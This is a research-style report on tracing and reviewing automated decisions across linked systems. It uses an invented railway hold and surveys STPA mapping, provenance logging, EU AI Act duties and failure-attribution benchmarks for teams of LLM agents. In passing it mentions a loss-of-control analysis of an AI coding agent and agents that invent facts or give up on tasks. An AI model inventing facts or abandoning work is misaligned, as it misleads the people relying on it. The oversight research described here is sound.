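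The gateway's row shows that a threshold decided the outcome, and that nobody can say who is responsible for it. The last row describes a link that should exist. The controller can object to this hold but cannot correct the information behind it. If the controller releases the train, the gateway will still report the points as unavailable, and the rescheduler may hold the next train for the same reason. The controller would then have another 40 seconds to object.

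One remedy would be a form where the controller or the track crew enters an inspection report, which the gateway then combines with the detector's estimate. With the earlier figures, the track crew's report would be enough to release this train, but not a train held on an estimate of 99%. Somebody would still have to decide who may enter reports and how soon reports expire.

### Would two analysts draw the same map?

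One analysis probably won't find every problem. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied three methods to one scenario, an AI coding agent working inside the company that developed it. A relative of STPA that works from published documents revealed duties with no named owner, including four safeguards whose rules nobody appeared to be responsible for writing. The gateway's threshold has the same problem. STPA itself revealed delays that could make a valid intervention useless. FRAM, which examines ordinary variation in how people work, showed how safeguards could gradually weaken. Carlucci and colleagues add that different analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards.

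*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2022) supports this caution. Participants applied STPA or one of two other systems methods on two separate occasions. STPA identified the most risks, but consistency between occasions and accuracy were only weak to moderate for all three methods. The differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

Two other studies are more favourable to STPA. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) compared four methods against a benchmark analysis. STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest false alarm rate, but only one analyst used each method, so the result may partly reflect differences in the analysts' skill. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with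 two older methods that concentrate on failures of individual parts. STPA was 12% more effective than one and 21% more effective than the other, but the participants, who had little or no experience, took on average 22 and 28 minutes longer with STPA than with the older methods.

Combining several people's analyses seems to help. *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* (Dallat, Salmon and Goode) found that another systems method reached high validity when the participants' analyses were pooled. Pooling also brings in people who know different parts of the system. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. The tool applies written legal rules instead of a learned model, but the mapping problem is similar.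 Six people annotated a map based mainly on the city's public register of algorithms. City staff added the political bodies that approve the tool. Campaigners added ways to complain and questioned whether the risk assessments still applied to the current version. Staff of the municipal ombudsman, who mediates between citizens and the city, added the least, but noticed that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map.

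Language models can now draft parts of an STPA. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, so that the model can't skip any. With models from five vendors, it produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. An early version compared the models' analyses by matching labels, so it reported total disagreement when the models had only given the same controllers different names. Some disagreement between human analysts may also come from differences in wording. If so, the owners could reduce it with little effort by agreeing on a name for each system and link before anyone starts drawing.

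Finding out whether a map is complete is much harder. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests comparing the causes that analysts identified with the hazards that people report over a system's lifetime. Researchers more often compare methods with each other. The comparisons above mostly concern risks and hazards, and don't establish whether a map helps an operator explain an AI decision.

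### What owners withhold, and links that nobody draws

A map is only as good as the information that owners provide. The Dutch register listed two impact assessments that the city had carried out on the welfare tool, but not who took part or what they found. City staff let de Troya and colleagues read one of them. Under error rates, it gave no figure, only the statement that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached". An outsider with only the register could not have known that the assessment lacked an error rate.

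The register also stressed that a caseworker makes the final decision. One campaigner pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide, such as time pressure or the need to justify disagreeing with the tool. The map's entry for "who can stop it" may therefore be formally correct but misleading. Human Reliability's *Human factors safety critical task analysis (SCTA)* draws on Steve Shorrock's distinction between work as people do it, as the instructions prescribe it, and as people are willing to disclose it. Workshops and interviews mostly produce the disclosed version, especially when the practice breaks a rule. Watching a few shifts in the control room would be a useful check.

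A map can also leave things out for reasons other than secrecy. Leveson and Thomas describe their four categories of unsafe control action as provably complete, but the proof covers only the ways a given command can be unsafe. The analyst can still leave out a command or the system that sends it. They also note that control structures don't usually show purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are to each other.

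This is a serious limitation for systems of systems, because emergent behaviour may spread through those relationships. The trains that shut down together on 9 August 2019 shared a power supply but sent each other no data, and a diagram of software messages would not have shown the clash between Uber's and Volvo's radars. Operators could take the easy precaution of listing what the constituent systems share, including power, radio frequencies, suppliers and staff, as well as what they send to each other, though nobody can guarantee that the list is complete.

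### Who keeps the map current?

Maps also go out of date when the AI changes. In the European Defence Agency's drone scenario, the AI may behave differently with each new version, so operators have to adjust their expectations through training. The railway map would be wrong after the supplier retrained the detector, and nothing on the controller's screen would show this.

The people who join the systems together are the natural choice to maintain the map. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) calls them integrators. The paper concerns AI that advises political and military leaders on whether to go to war, but the role exists elsewhere. Integrators work between the developers, who know the model, and the users, who know the work, and who may not understand each other well. Their job continues after the system goes live, because the system still needs maintenance, updates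 and plans for an emergency shutdown. Müller and colleagues want integrators to have clear instructions, comprehensive documentation and regular discussions with users, but they have not tested whether this prevents errors.

On the railway, the nearest equivalent is the team that runs the gateway, since it handles both the supplier's estimates and the reports sent to the rescheduler. Each owner could be responsible for the rows that describe its own outputs, with a date and software version on every row. The gateway team would combine the rows, and controllers would tell the team whenever the map didn't match what they saw.

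This arrangement has some weak points. Müller and colleagues observe that most people don't notice integrators who do their job well, that some integrators are temporary contractors, and that powerful users can overrule them. The gateway team also has no authority over the supplier or the train company. Unless their contracts require both to give notice before changing a model, a threshold or a message format, the team may learn of the change only when trains start to run late.

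## What must be recorded so that a decision can be traced?

A map shows only what the gateway normally sends to the rescheduler. An investigator needs records to find out what the gateway sent at 08:14 on a particular morning, which version of the detector's model was running, and what the controller had on the screen. Somebody has to choose in advance what to record, because nobody can log a message after the event.

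### Following the data

Decision provenance adapts a technique from science. Some researchers record where their data came from, how they processed it and where it went, so that others can repeat their analysis. Singh and colleagues proposed keeping similar records for automated decisions, and following the data as it moves between programs and companies. They call the path from inputs to effects a "decision pipeline", and compare following it to how manufacturers track parts through a supply chain.

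The pipeline includes choices people make at the design stage. For the nine-minute hold, it would cover the data the supplier used to train the detector and the choice of 0.60 as the threshold, as well as the sensor readings and the gateway's report.

Provenance records can also help while a system is running. Singh and colleagues suggest that software could ignore inputs from an unreliable source, or stop a model from processing data that clearly differs from its training data. On the railway, every estimate could carry the version number of the model that produced it. The gateway could then alert its team when an unfamiliar version appeared, even if the supplier had not announced an update.

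Owners have some reason to cooperate, because good records can clear them of blame as well as establish it. But the 2018 paper is a proposal and describes no working system that spans several owners. It lists the capture, storage and trustworthiness of the records as open problems.

### Recording how the system came about

Records of data flows don't show why an organisation bought a system or who approved its settings. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) therefore extends the idea to what it calls reviewability, which means keeping the records a reviewer would need to assess the whole process, including its human decisions.

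Their model is English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. The courts mostly don't ask whether a decision was right. They ask whether the public body considered the relevant information, ignored what was irrelevant and avoided any appearance of bias. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, so a court may be able to review a decision from the records of how officials made it, without an explanation of the decision itself. Cobbe and colleagues think that reviewers could treat automated decisions in much the same way. They divide the process into four stages:

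- commissioning, which covers the system's purpose, its purchase and any assessment of its risks
- model building, from collecting the data to testing the model
- decision-making, which includes the consequences of each decision
- investigation, meaning audits and what the organisation discloses.

The railway map had no name beside the gateway's threshold. Commissioning records, such as meeting minutes or a consultant's report, might provide one. Cobbe and colleagues call it "unwitting opacity" when the people responsible for a system never thought to keep such records.

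They also set four tests for a useful record. It should be relevant to the people who will ask for an account, accurate (which includes being complete and representative), proportionate, and comprehensible to its readers. Recording everything fails these tests, because it invades privacy and can bury the important facts. An incomplete record can also mislead people about where a problem lies. If the rescheduler's logs are the best on the railway, investigators may well start there and never examine the threshold.

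These tests are sensible, but Cobbe and colleagues leave each organisation to apply them case by case. That is risky in a system of systems, because the supplier, the infrastructure manager and the train company could each keep records that suit their own auditors, and the three sets might still be incompatible.

Norval, Cobbe and Singh (2021), in *Towards an accountable Internet of Things*, apply reviewability directly to systems of systems. Their most basic record shows only that one organisation used another's service and passed the result to a third. This explains very little, but an investigator can use it to find out whom to contact. They also point out that people may reuse a component in ways its designers didn't foresee. A temperature sensor installed to control a building's climate might later influence health wearables, so the sensor's supplier can't predict everyone who will need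 its records.

### The nine-minute hold, written out

None of these papers lays down a list of fields. A workable approach for the railway would be for each system to write a numbered record whenever it passes something on, and to include that number in the message. The receiving system would then store the number in its own record. With invented details, the trace of the nine-minute hold might look like this:

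| Field | Detector | Gateway | Rescheduler | Controller's desk | Crew system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record number | D-881 | G-302 | R-57 | C-12 | K-9 |
| Record it used | Sensor file 20931 | D-881 | G-302 | R-57 | R-57, C-12 |
| Time | 08:14:02.0 | 08:14:02.3 | 08:14:05.0 | 08:14:05 to 08:14:45 | 08:14:47.0 |
| Input as received | Sensor readings | 0.62 | "Unavailable" | Proposed hold and its reason, on screen | Nine-minute hold |
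| Output | Fault probability | "Unavailable" | Hold train for nine minutes | Opened the reason at 08:14:38; no objection | Driver reassigned |
| Confidence | 0.62 | Not passed on | None | Not asked | None |
| Version and configuration | Model 3.2 | Software 1.8; threshold 0.60 | Planner 7.1; no confirmation of faults required | Screen layout 12 | Roster software 5.4 |
| Rule applied | None; learned model | 0.60 or more means unavailable | No trains over unavailable points | 40 seconds to object | Reassign driver if hold exceeds five minutes |
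| Alternatives considered | No fault (0.38) | "Available" | Parallel line; not listed as open | Object | Spare driver; none free |

The record numbers link the records in a trace. It seems better for each record to list the numbers of the earlier records it was based on than to rely on a single identifier for the whole trace. Engineers often attach such an identifier to a request at the start and pass it along unchanged, which works well when one request leads to one result. But the detector produces estimates all day, before it is clear which of them will cause a train to be held, and one report of "unavailable" may cause several trains to be held.

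Omitting the number G-302 from the rescheduler's record would damage the trace most. The rescheduler's input is one word, which the gateway may send hundreds of times a day about different points. Without the number, an investigator would have to match the two logs by time. If their clocks differed by a few seconds, the investigator could trace the hold to the wrong set of points or to none.

Record numbers also show the order of the machines' messages without relying on clocks, since a system can't use a record before it exists. The track crew's phone call has no record number, so an investigator has to place it by its logged time. Suppose the call ended at 08:13:50, 15 seconds before the proposed hold appeared. If the phone recorder's clock ran a minute fast, the log would show 08:14:50, five seconds after the controller's time to object had run out. The investigator would wrongly conclude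 that the controller heard too late. To put two unlinked events in order, an investigator needs clocks that differ by less than the time between the events.

The chain doesn't break if the other fields are missing, but each allows an investigator to answer a particular question. Recording the input both as sent and as received shows whether it changed in transit. If the detector sent 0.596 and the gateway rounded it to 0.60, the rounding would have caused the train to be held. Recording the model version allows an investigator to replay the decision with the same model. A retrained detector might return 0.57, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the old model had never reported a likely fault.

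The list of alternatives helps explain why the train didn't take the parallel line. The rescheduler considered that line but had no report that it was open, so the next place to look is the gateway. "No objection" could mean that the controller agreed, hesitated or was looking at another screen. Knowing when the controller opened the reason narrows this down, but only the controller can explain the rest.

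Inactive components also need records, as the missing data on Volvo's braking system in the Tempe crash showed. Regularly recording that a component is off, and who switched it off, would take little storage space.

### How much to keep, and where

Software can capture these records in two ways, which Singh and colleagues call disclosed and observed. In disclosed capture, developers write instructions into each program to record particular things. This keeps the log short but misses whatever the developers didn't think of. In observed capture, the underlying platform, such as the operating system, records all the data that passes between programs. This misses less but produces enormous logs, and it usually can't follow data beyond the platform. Neither method can capture what the controller was thinking. Singh and colleagues expect most organisations to need a combination, with some entries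 made by hand.

A rough calculation suggests that the owners can easily keep every message between systems but will find it harder to decide whether to keep the raw sensor readings. Suppose the network has 1,000 detectors, and each sends one estimate per second in a 200-byte record. That comes to 86 million records a day but only about 17 gigabytes, or roughly three terabytes in six months, which fits on a single disk. If each detector also takes 10,000 sensor readings per second at two bytes each, the readings come to 1.7 terabytes a day, or about 315 terabytes in six months.

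Any rule for selective capture should keep the readings that led to a report of "unavailable", readings from just below the threshold, and a random sample of the rest. The others can be deleted after a few days. Keeping only the "unavailable" readings would destroy the evidence of the more dangerous mistake, in which an estimate of 0.59 lets a train run over faulty points.

Singh and colleagues point out that the volume and sensitivity of the records make it likely that each organisation will keep its own. Somebody then has to reconcile them. A single central store would be easiest to search, but in a system of systems without a central authority, it may be unclear who would run it. A reasonable compromise is a shared index that contains only record numbers, times and owners. The owners would keep the contents and give them to investigators who had a right to ask for them.

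The contents would still need a common format. Singh and colleagues point to PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing data, the activities that used or produced it, and the people or organisations responsible. The owners would have to extend it to cover railway matters such as points and holds.

### Alteration, privacy and trade secrets

An owner whose records may expose it to a lawsuit has a motive to change them. One inexpensive protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the record produces a different fingerprint. The logging system computes each fingerprint from the new record and the previous fingerprint:

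hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is the new record, H is the hash function and hₙ is the new fingerprint. Anyone who alters record 50 must recompute every fingerprint from the 50th onwards. An owner can do this to its own log in seconds, but the other owners will notice if they already hold a copy of a later fingerprint. The railway's companies could exchange their latest fingerprints every hour without revealing their logs. Exchanging fingerprints would not show whether a record was true when the system wrote it, or whether the system left something out.

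Privacy is a reason to record less. Norval and colleagues argue that reviewability doesn't necessarily require storing personal data, since metadata about the processing is often enough. To trace the second train's delay, for instance, an investigator needs to know that the crew system moved a driver, but not the driver's name. The controller's column raises a harder problem because it records an employee's work second by second. If the control centre used it to rate controllers, they would have good reason to resist it. The owners could agree in advance to open that column only after an incident.

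Secrecy can also prevent people from tracing a decision, even when the technical records are complete. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian case in which an applicant could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and its workings were protected intellectual property. They recommend that buyers secure the right to audit suppliers and to compel them to provide information. The best time to do this is before signing the contract, while the buyer can still choose another supplier.

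### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed general rules on AI logs. The articles below follow the wording in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act after its July 2026 revision. A "provider" is roughly the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system. (The Act calls both of them "operators", a word that elsewhere here means the person supervising the system.) For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, the main duties are as follows:

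- The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime (Article 12).
- Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26).
- Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years (Article 18).
- Providers must give the authorities access to logs under their control, on a reasoned request (Article 21).
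- A provider and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act (Article 25).

Article 12 specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as facial images. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, the logs must cover events relevant to detecting risks and monitoring the system, with a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". A provider could meet this requirement without recording the alternatives to a decision or what the operator saw.

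The six-month minimum is also a problem for chains of systems. If the train company keeps its logs for three years and the supplier deletes its own after six months, an investigator who arrives in the seventh month can trace the second train's delay only as far back as the gateway. The supplier would still have documentation of how the detector worked in general, but no record of what it did that morning.

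None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them after difficulties that its preamble attributes partly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI connected with the regulated products in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is not settled whether retraining the detector would count as such a change.

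The Act also excludes AI systems that organisations supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It would therefore not require logging for the armed drone in the European Defence Agency's scenario, though a defence ministry could. A supplier that sells the same image classifier to armies and civilian buyers must still follow the Act for its civilian sales.

### Do the rules reach a chain of systems?

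If the invented railway were in the EU, the Act would apply to it mostly through rail law, just as it works through sector laws in several other areas, including aviation and road vehicles. When the European Commission writes certain detailed rail rules about AI safety components, it must take account of the Act's technical requirements, including Article 12. But the rail provision doesn't refer to the separate section of the Act that contains the articles on retention, access for the authorities and agreements with suppliers.

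The railway's systems may not count as safety components either. According to the preamble to the European Union's amending regulation, the term excludes AI intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency, so a rescheduler that only reduces delays would probably not qualify. The detector's status depends on the provider's intended purpose. It would probably qualify if the supplier sells it to prevent derailments, but not if the supplier sells it only to make maintenance more efficient.

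The gateway is probably not an AI system. The Act's definition requires a system to infer how to generate its outputs, whereas the gateway compares a number with a threshold that somebody chose. So the Act might not require anyone to log the step that turned 0.62 into "unavailable", even though that step held the train.

Even if the Act covered every system in the chain, Article 12 would apply to each one separately. It doesn't require a shared identifier or synchronised clocks. Article 25 comes closest to linking different owners, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to agree terms with the suppliers whose products they use or integrate in those systems. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (smaller companies face the lower figure). But this duty seems unlikely to bind the train company and the control centre, which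 only exchange messages.

The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for agreements with suppliers. These terms could easily include a clause that requires each party to store the other's record numbers.

Technical standards could fill some of the gaps. ISO/IEC 24970 will contain requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, according to its ISO catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Voting on the ISO draft closed on 10 February 2026. The catalogue lists the standard as "under publication", with final production steps taking up to seven weeks, while StandICT.eu's page of the same title lists it as a final draft. A German version is also in preparation, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, Germany's standards body. A separate European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human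 oversight.

A common log format would make it easier to compare the detector's records with the rescheduler's. The published scope of ISO/IEC 24970 covers event logging in AI systems but doesn't mention links between systems with different owners, so the railway's companies would probably still need their own agreement on record numbers, clocks and retention.

### How far organisations can trace decisions now

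The interviews that Bosch and colleagues conducted in March and April 2026 give some idea of current practice. The interviews led to a scale of five levels:

| Level | What the organisation can do |
|---|---|
| Opaque | Nobody can reconstruct the AI's decisions |
| Post-hoc | Explanations are available on request, but the organisation doesn't keep them systematically |
| Logged | The system records decision traces automatically, and people can search them |
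| Linked | The traces connect to requirements, design constraints and policies |
| End-to-end | People can trace decisions fully and still understand the system as a whole |

All of the organisations aspired to end-to-end tracing, but none had achieved it. Bosch and colleagues placed two of their cases, one in driver-assistance software for cars and one in airline crew planning, at the "logged" level. An engineering lead at a bank called the lack of traceability a "significant issue", because staff were copying AI-generated material into their work with no record of where it came from.

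The study is mainly about generative AI in software engineering, and Bosch and colleagues chose participants for variety, not to represent industry as a whole. They also extrapolated some of the upper levels from what people said they needed. The scale combines the ability to trace decisions with the ability to understand the system, but an organisation may be able to reconstruct every decision of a system that nobody there understands. We therefore can't use the levels to estimate what share of organisations could trace a decision like the nine-minute hold. It is still significant that nobody reported end-to-end tracing, because the sample included defence, telecoms and banking, where one would expect better records than average.

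The scale doesn't directly measure tracing between companies either, because its "linked" level refers to requirements and policies, not another firm's logs. Some of the interviews suggest that such tracing would be even harder. The crew-planning lead said that customers owned much of the data and that the company didn't have full access to it. The consultant on underwater vehicles described a sensor from one company on a vehicle from another, with a third company managing the data and an energy company claiming the images because they showed its field. Every major energy company had its own answer to who owned what. Tracing that vehicle's decisions would require records from all four companies, and they would have to agree on who may keep and share the data before an engineer could link the records.

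## How is a decision trace reviewed, and how often does the review find the cause?

Linked records show what each system received and sent, but reviewers still have to work out which messages affected the outcome. They can't tell from the order of events alone, because an event can come just before a delay without contributing to it. They can test a suspected cause by replaying the decision with one thing changed.

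### Reviewing the nine-minute hold

A review can follow six steps:

1. Fix the outcome in question, including what should have happened instead.
2. Rebuild the sequence of events from the records.
3. Compare what each component received with what its source sent.
4. List the candidate causes.
5. Test each candidate by replay.
6. Record what remains uncertain.

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar procedure to debug teams of AI programs. It identifies a step that may be at fault, changes it, and reruns the task from that point to see whether the result improves.

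In the railway example, the first train left nine minutes late and a second train was also late, so the reviewer has two outcomes to explain. A reviewer who asks only why "the trains" were late may stop after finding one cause. The record numbers show the order of the messages, from the detector's estimate to the crew system's new roster, and the phone log shows that the track crew's call came before the hold appeared on the controller's screen.

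Every message arrived unchanged, but the rescheduler never received the probability of 0.62 or the track crew's report.

The candidate causes are the detector's estimate, the gateway's threshold, the rescheduler's setting that accepts a fault without confirmation, the controller's silence, and the crew system's rule for reassigning drivers. If an AI component explained its decision, that explanation is another candidate. It may differ from the actual cause, because the model generates it as new text that need not reflect the processing behind the decision.

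With the invented settings of the example, the replays would come out like this:

| Change in the replay | First train | Second train |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nine minutes late | Late |
| Gateway reports "available" | On time | On time |
| Threshold is 0.65 instead of 0.60 | On time | On time |
| Rescheduler requires confirmation of the fault | On time | On time |
| Controller objects before 08:14:45 | On time | On time |
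| Crew system removed; drivers keep their original trains | Nine minutes late | On time |

Changing the status to "available" prevents the hold and everything that followed from it, while removing the crew system prevents only the second delay. The two outcomes therefore share some causes but not all. The train company could have prevented the second delay by changing its own rule, but it could not have released the first train.

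A replay can find a cause that is not a mistake. Here, the gateway did what its settings required. The events of one morning also can't show that the detector was wrong, because even if its estimates are accurate, 38% of the points it gives a 0.62 probability of being faulty will turn out to work. To judge its accuracy, the supplier would have to compare many such estimates with inspection results.

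The controller's part is even harder. Entering an objection in the replay shows how the rescheduler would have responded, but not why the controller didn't object. The controller also now knows the outcome, so can't face the same decision again. The review should list both questions as open.

### When a replay misleads

The row with no change checks whether the replay reproduces what happened, though it is easy to skip. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a claim about why an AI agent failed needs a rerun as evidence, because a reader of the transcript can't distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. They also found that reruns can go wrong without anyone noticing.

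Researchers saved the state of a test program at 24 points and restored five copies of each. The copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points, or at 20 when the simulated tools failed more often. The saved state omitted the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, which determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers restored that position as well, every copy matched the original.

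The final scores were the same throughout, so checking only the end result would have missed the problem. Because the program followed a fixed script instead of an AI model, the experiment doesn't measure how often replays of AI decisions go wrong. It does show that agreement between replays is weak evidence that they are faithful. If the rescheduler doesn't propose a nine-minute hold in a replay where nothing has been changed, the reviewer should look for missing information, such as the positions of other trains at 08:14:05, before testing any causes.

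Some AI models can't repeat a decision exactly. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) notes that the outputs of language models on shared servers vary even at settings meant to remove randomness, partly because the server's calculations depend on how many requests it processes together. Shah therefore runs each replay many times and reports the spread of outcomes. Suppose a rescheduler of this kind holds the train in 90% of unchanged replays and in 10% of replays with the status changed to "available". The status affects the decision, but comparing one replay of each kind would show no difference 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9).

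The component may also fail to carry out the change. Ma and colleagues classed 29% to 67% of their tests as inconclusive, depending on the set of tasks, usually for this reason. In one test, they told a web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. The task failed again, but that failure does not show whether the suspected cause was right.

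A reviewer can also overcount a delay when its causes act jointly. The hold had four necessary conditions, from the detector's estimate to the controller's silence, and changing any one of them saves nine minutes. A reviewer who tests them one at a time and adds up the results will therefore get 36 minutes for a nine-minute delay. Shah avoids this with the Shapley value, which averages how much each cause adds over every order in which the causes could be introduced. The hold appears only when the fourth condition is in place, and each condition comes fourth in a quarter of the orders, so each receives 2.25 minutes.

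Shah tested the method on an artificial system in which two steps had to go wrong together, and the method gave the steps nearly equal shares, 0.44 and 0.45. But the shares depend on how the reviewer divides up the system. If the reviewer lists the detector's sensor and its model as two necessary causes instead of one, there are five shares of 1.8 minutes, and the supplier's total rises from 2.25 minutes to 3.6. Companies should agree on the list of causes before using the shares to split a bill.

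Testing one change at a time can miss a cause. If a signal fault had also blocked the route, reporting the points as available would have released nothing, and the reviewer might have wrongly ruled out the gateway as a cause. Reviewers should therefore also test some combinations of causes.

### Which step was decisive?

To measure how well reviewers find causes, researchers usually ask them to name a single "decisive step", but not all researchers define the term the same way.

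Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025, defines the decisive step as the earliest one at which replacing a wrong action with a right one would have turned failure into success. TraceElephant, a benchmark introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. An earlier mistake doesn't count if somebody whose job was to correct it still could. Shah looks for the latest step at which deciding again could still rescue the task.

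Under the first definition, the decisive step in the railway example is the detector's estimate, if 0.62 for working points counts as wrong. If it doesn't, the next candidate is the gateway's report. Under the other two definitions, the decisive step is the controller's failure to object. The same trace can therefore lead a reviewer to a supplier, an infrastructure manager or an individual employee, depending on a definition the reviewer may never have stated.

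### How often reviewers find it

The best measurements come from teams of language-model agents, in which several AI agents with different roles, such as planning or searching the web, exchange messages to complete a task. When a team fails, another language model reads the log and names the agent and step it judges responsible. Researchers compare its answers with human experts' labels.

| Benchmark and reviewer | Material | Correct agent | Correct step |
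|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, original 2025 results | Agents' outputs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant | Agents' outputs | About 54% | About 17% |
| TraceElephant | Full traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant | Full traces and replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When short traces, newer models | Agents' outputs | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Who&When long traces, newer models | Agents' outputs | 82.1% | 39.3% |

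Who&When covers failures from 127 systems, and TraceElephant covers 220 failures from three. Chen and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o, an older model, so the differences between their conditions are more useful than the absolute figures, which are out of date. Full traces, which include what each agent received and how the system was set up, nearly doubled how often the review identified the correct step. Removing the inputs alone lowered step accuracy from 30% to 19%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the important gap in ordinary logs is the information each component had when it decided, not its written reasoning.

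Replay added much less, helping the reviewer identify the correct step in about six more of 220 failures. But the replay was limited. The reviewer changed the input to a suspected step and watched only the next three steps, which did not show whether the whole task would have succeeded.

These TraceElephant reviewers also knew the right answer to each task or, for software tasks, whether the tests had passed. Without this information, step accuracy with full traces fell to 26.1%. The railway equivalent would be a reviewer who doesn't know whether the points worked.

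The newer figures come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The table gives the best result in each column, and no single model achieved all of them. The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 63 short traces and 28 long ones, so a single long trace would move a score by more than three points. The improvement since 2025 is still large, and the newer models achieved it using outputs alone.

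Zheng and colleagues also found that models can contain more information about a failure than is in their answers. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity of one small model identified the right step in 47.6% of short traces, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3%.

Early causes seem to be especially hard to find. In one of the TraceElephant systems, reviewers found 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third of the trace and 52% of those in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that early planning mistakes may become visible only after later work fails. The gateway's threshold would be an extreme case, because somebody chose it long before the first record in the trace.

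### Do human experts agree?

A reviewer can't score well if the labels are doubtful. Three annotators labelled the TraceElephant failures. Before the annotators discussed any cases, Chen and colleagues measured their agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The annotators then discussed the difficult cases until they agreed on every label.

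*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found much less agreement. Three experts each marked every step they thought had contributed to each of 289 failures. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some of this disagreement may be because one expert was more thorough than another. But the paper argues that many failures have several defensible causes, because experts differ on what the agents should have done. For example, one expert may expect the agents to search the web first, while another is happy for them to start by writing code.

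Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 of the Who&When cases and considered the labels uncertain in 14. In seven of those, they found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-4o found the labelled step in 24% of the uncertain cases and 44% of the others, so some of the low scores are due to uncertain labels as well as the reviewer's mistakes.

Reviewers answer broader questions more consistently. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) examined whether a failure in a software task was the agent's fault or the task's. Human agreement was 0.929 on a similar scale (Cohen's kappa or a close relative), and the best AI reviewer, which could run code to check its suspicions, reached 0.833. Railway investigators might do well to agree on which organisation's system to examine more closely before they debate the exact step.

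### High scores for the wrong reasons

A reviewer can also name the right step without understanding the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested a rule that always names the last step, whatever the log contains. The rule was right between 67% and 96% of the time on the paper's data.

The last-step rule did so well because most of the failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up while success was still possible. No action in such a run makes failure inevitable, so the labels mark the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end. Replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%), and on those the rule did little better than chance.

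A needless hold resembles these omissions. No action prevented the train from running on time, and the controller could have released it at any moment until 08:14:45. A reviewer who must name one step can name the moment when time ran out, but that explains very little.

Planted failures can also be misleading. The 12,326 failures in *Who&When Pro* (2026) come from replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. Xu and Gao (2026) noticed in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that in one of the *Who&When Pro* systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the inserted error, so picking the last step with any reasoning found the error in 310 of 311 cases.

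On another benchmark, Xu and Gao compared planted failures with natural ones. A simple classifier that read each turn in isolation found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, whereas GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The natural failures came mostly from different kinds of task, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a railway that tests its review software by planting faults in old logs should also test it on some real incidents.

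### If a later checker could have caught it

Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that invents a fact and a verifier that should catch the error two steps later but misses it. TraceElephant's definition assigns this failure to the verifier. That makes sense for developers, who need to know that the verifier doesn't work, but it can steer human supervisors' attention away from the agent that keeps inventing facts.

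On the railway, the controller is the later checker. The controller was responsible for objecting, had already heard that the points worked, and, by the earlier estimate, could have objected within the 40 seconds. TraceElephant's rule would therefore assign the whole failure to the controller.

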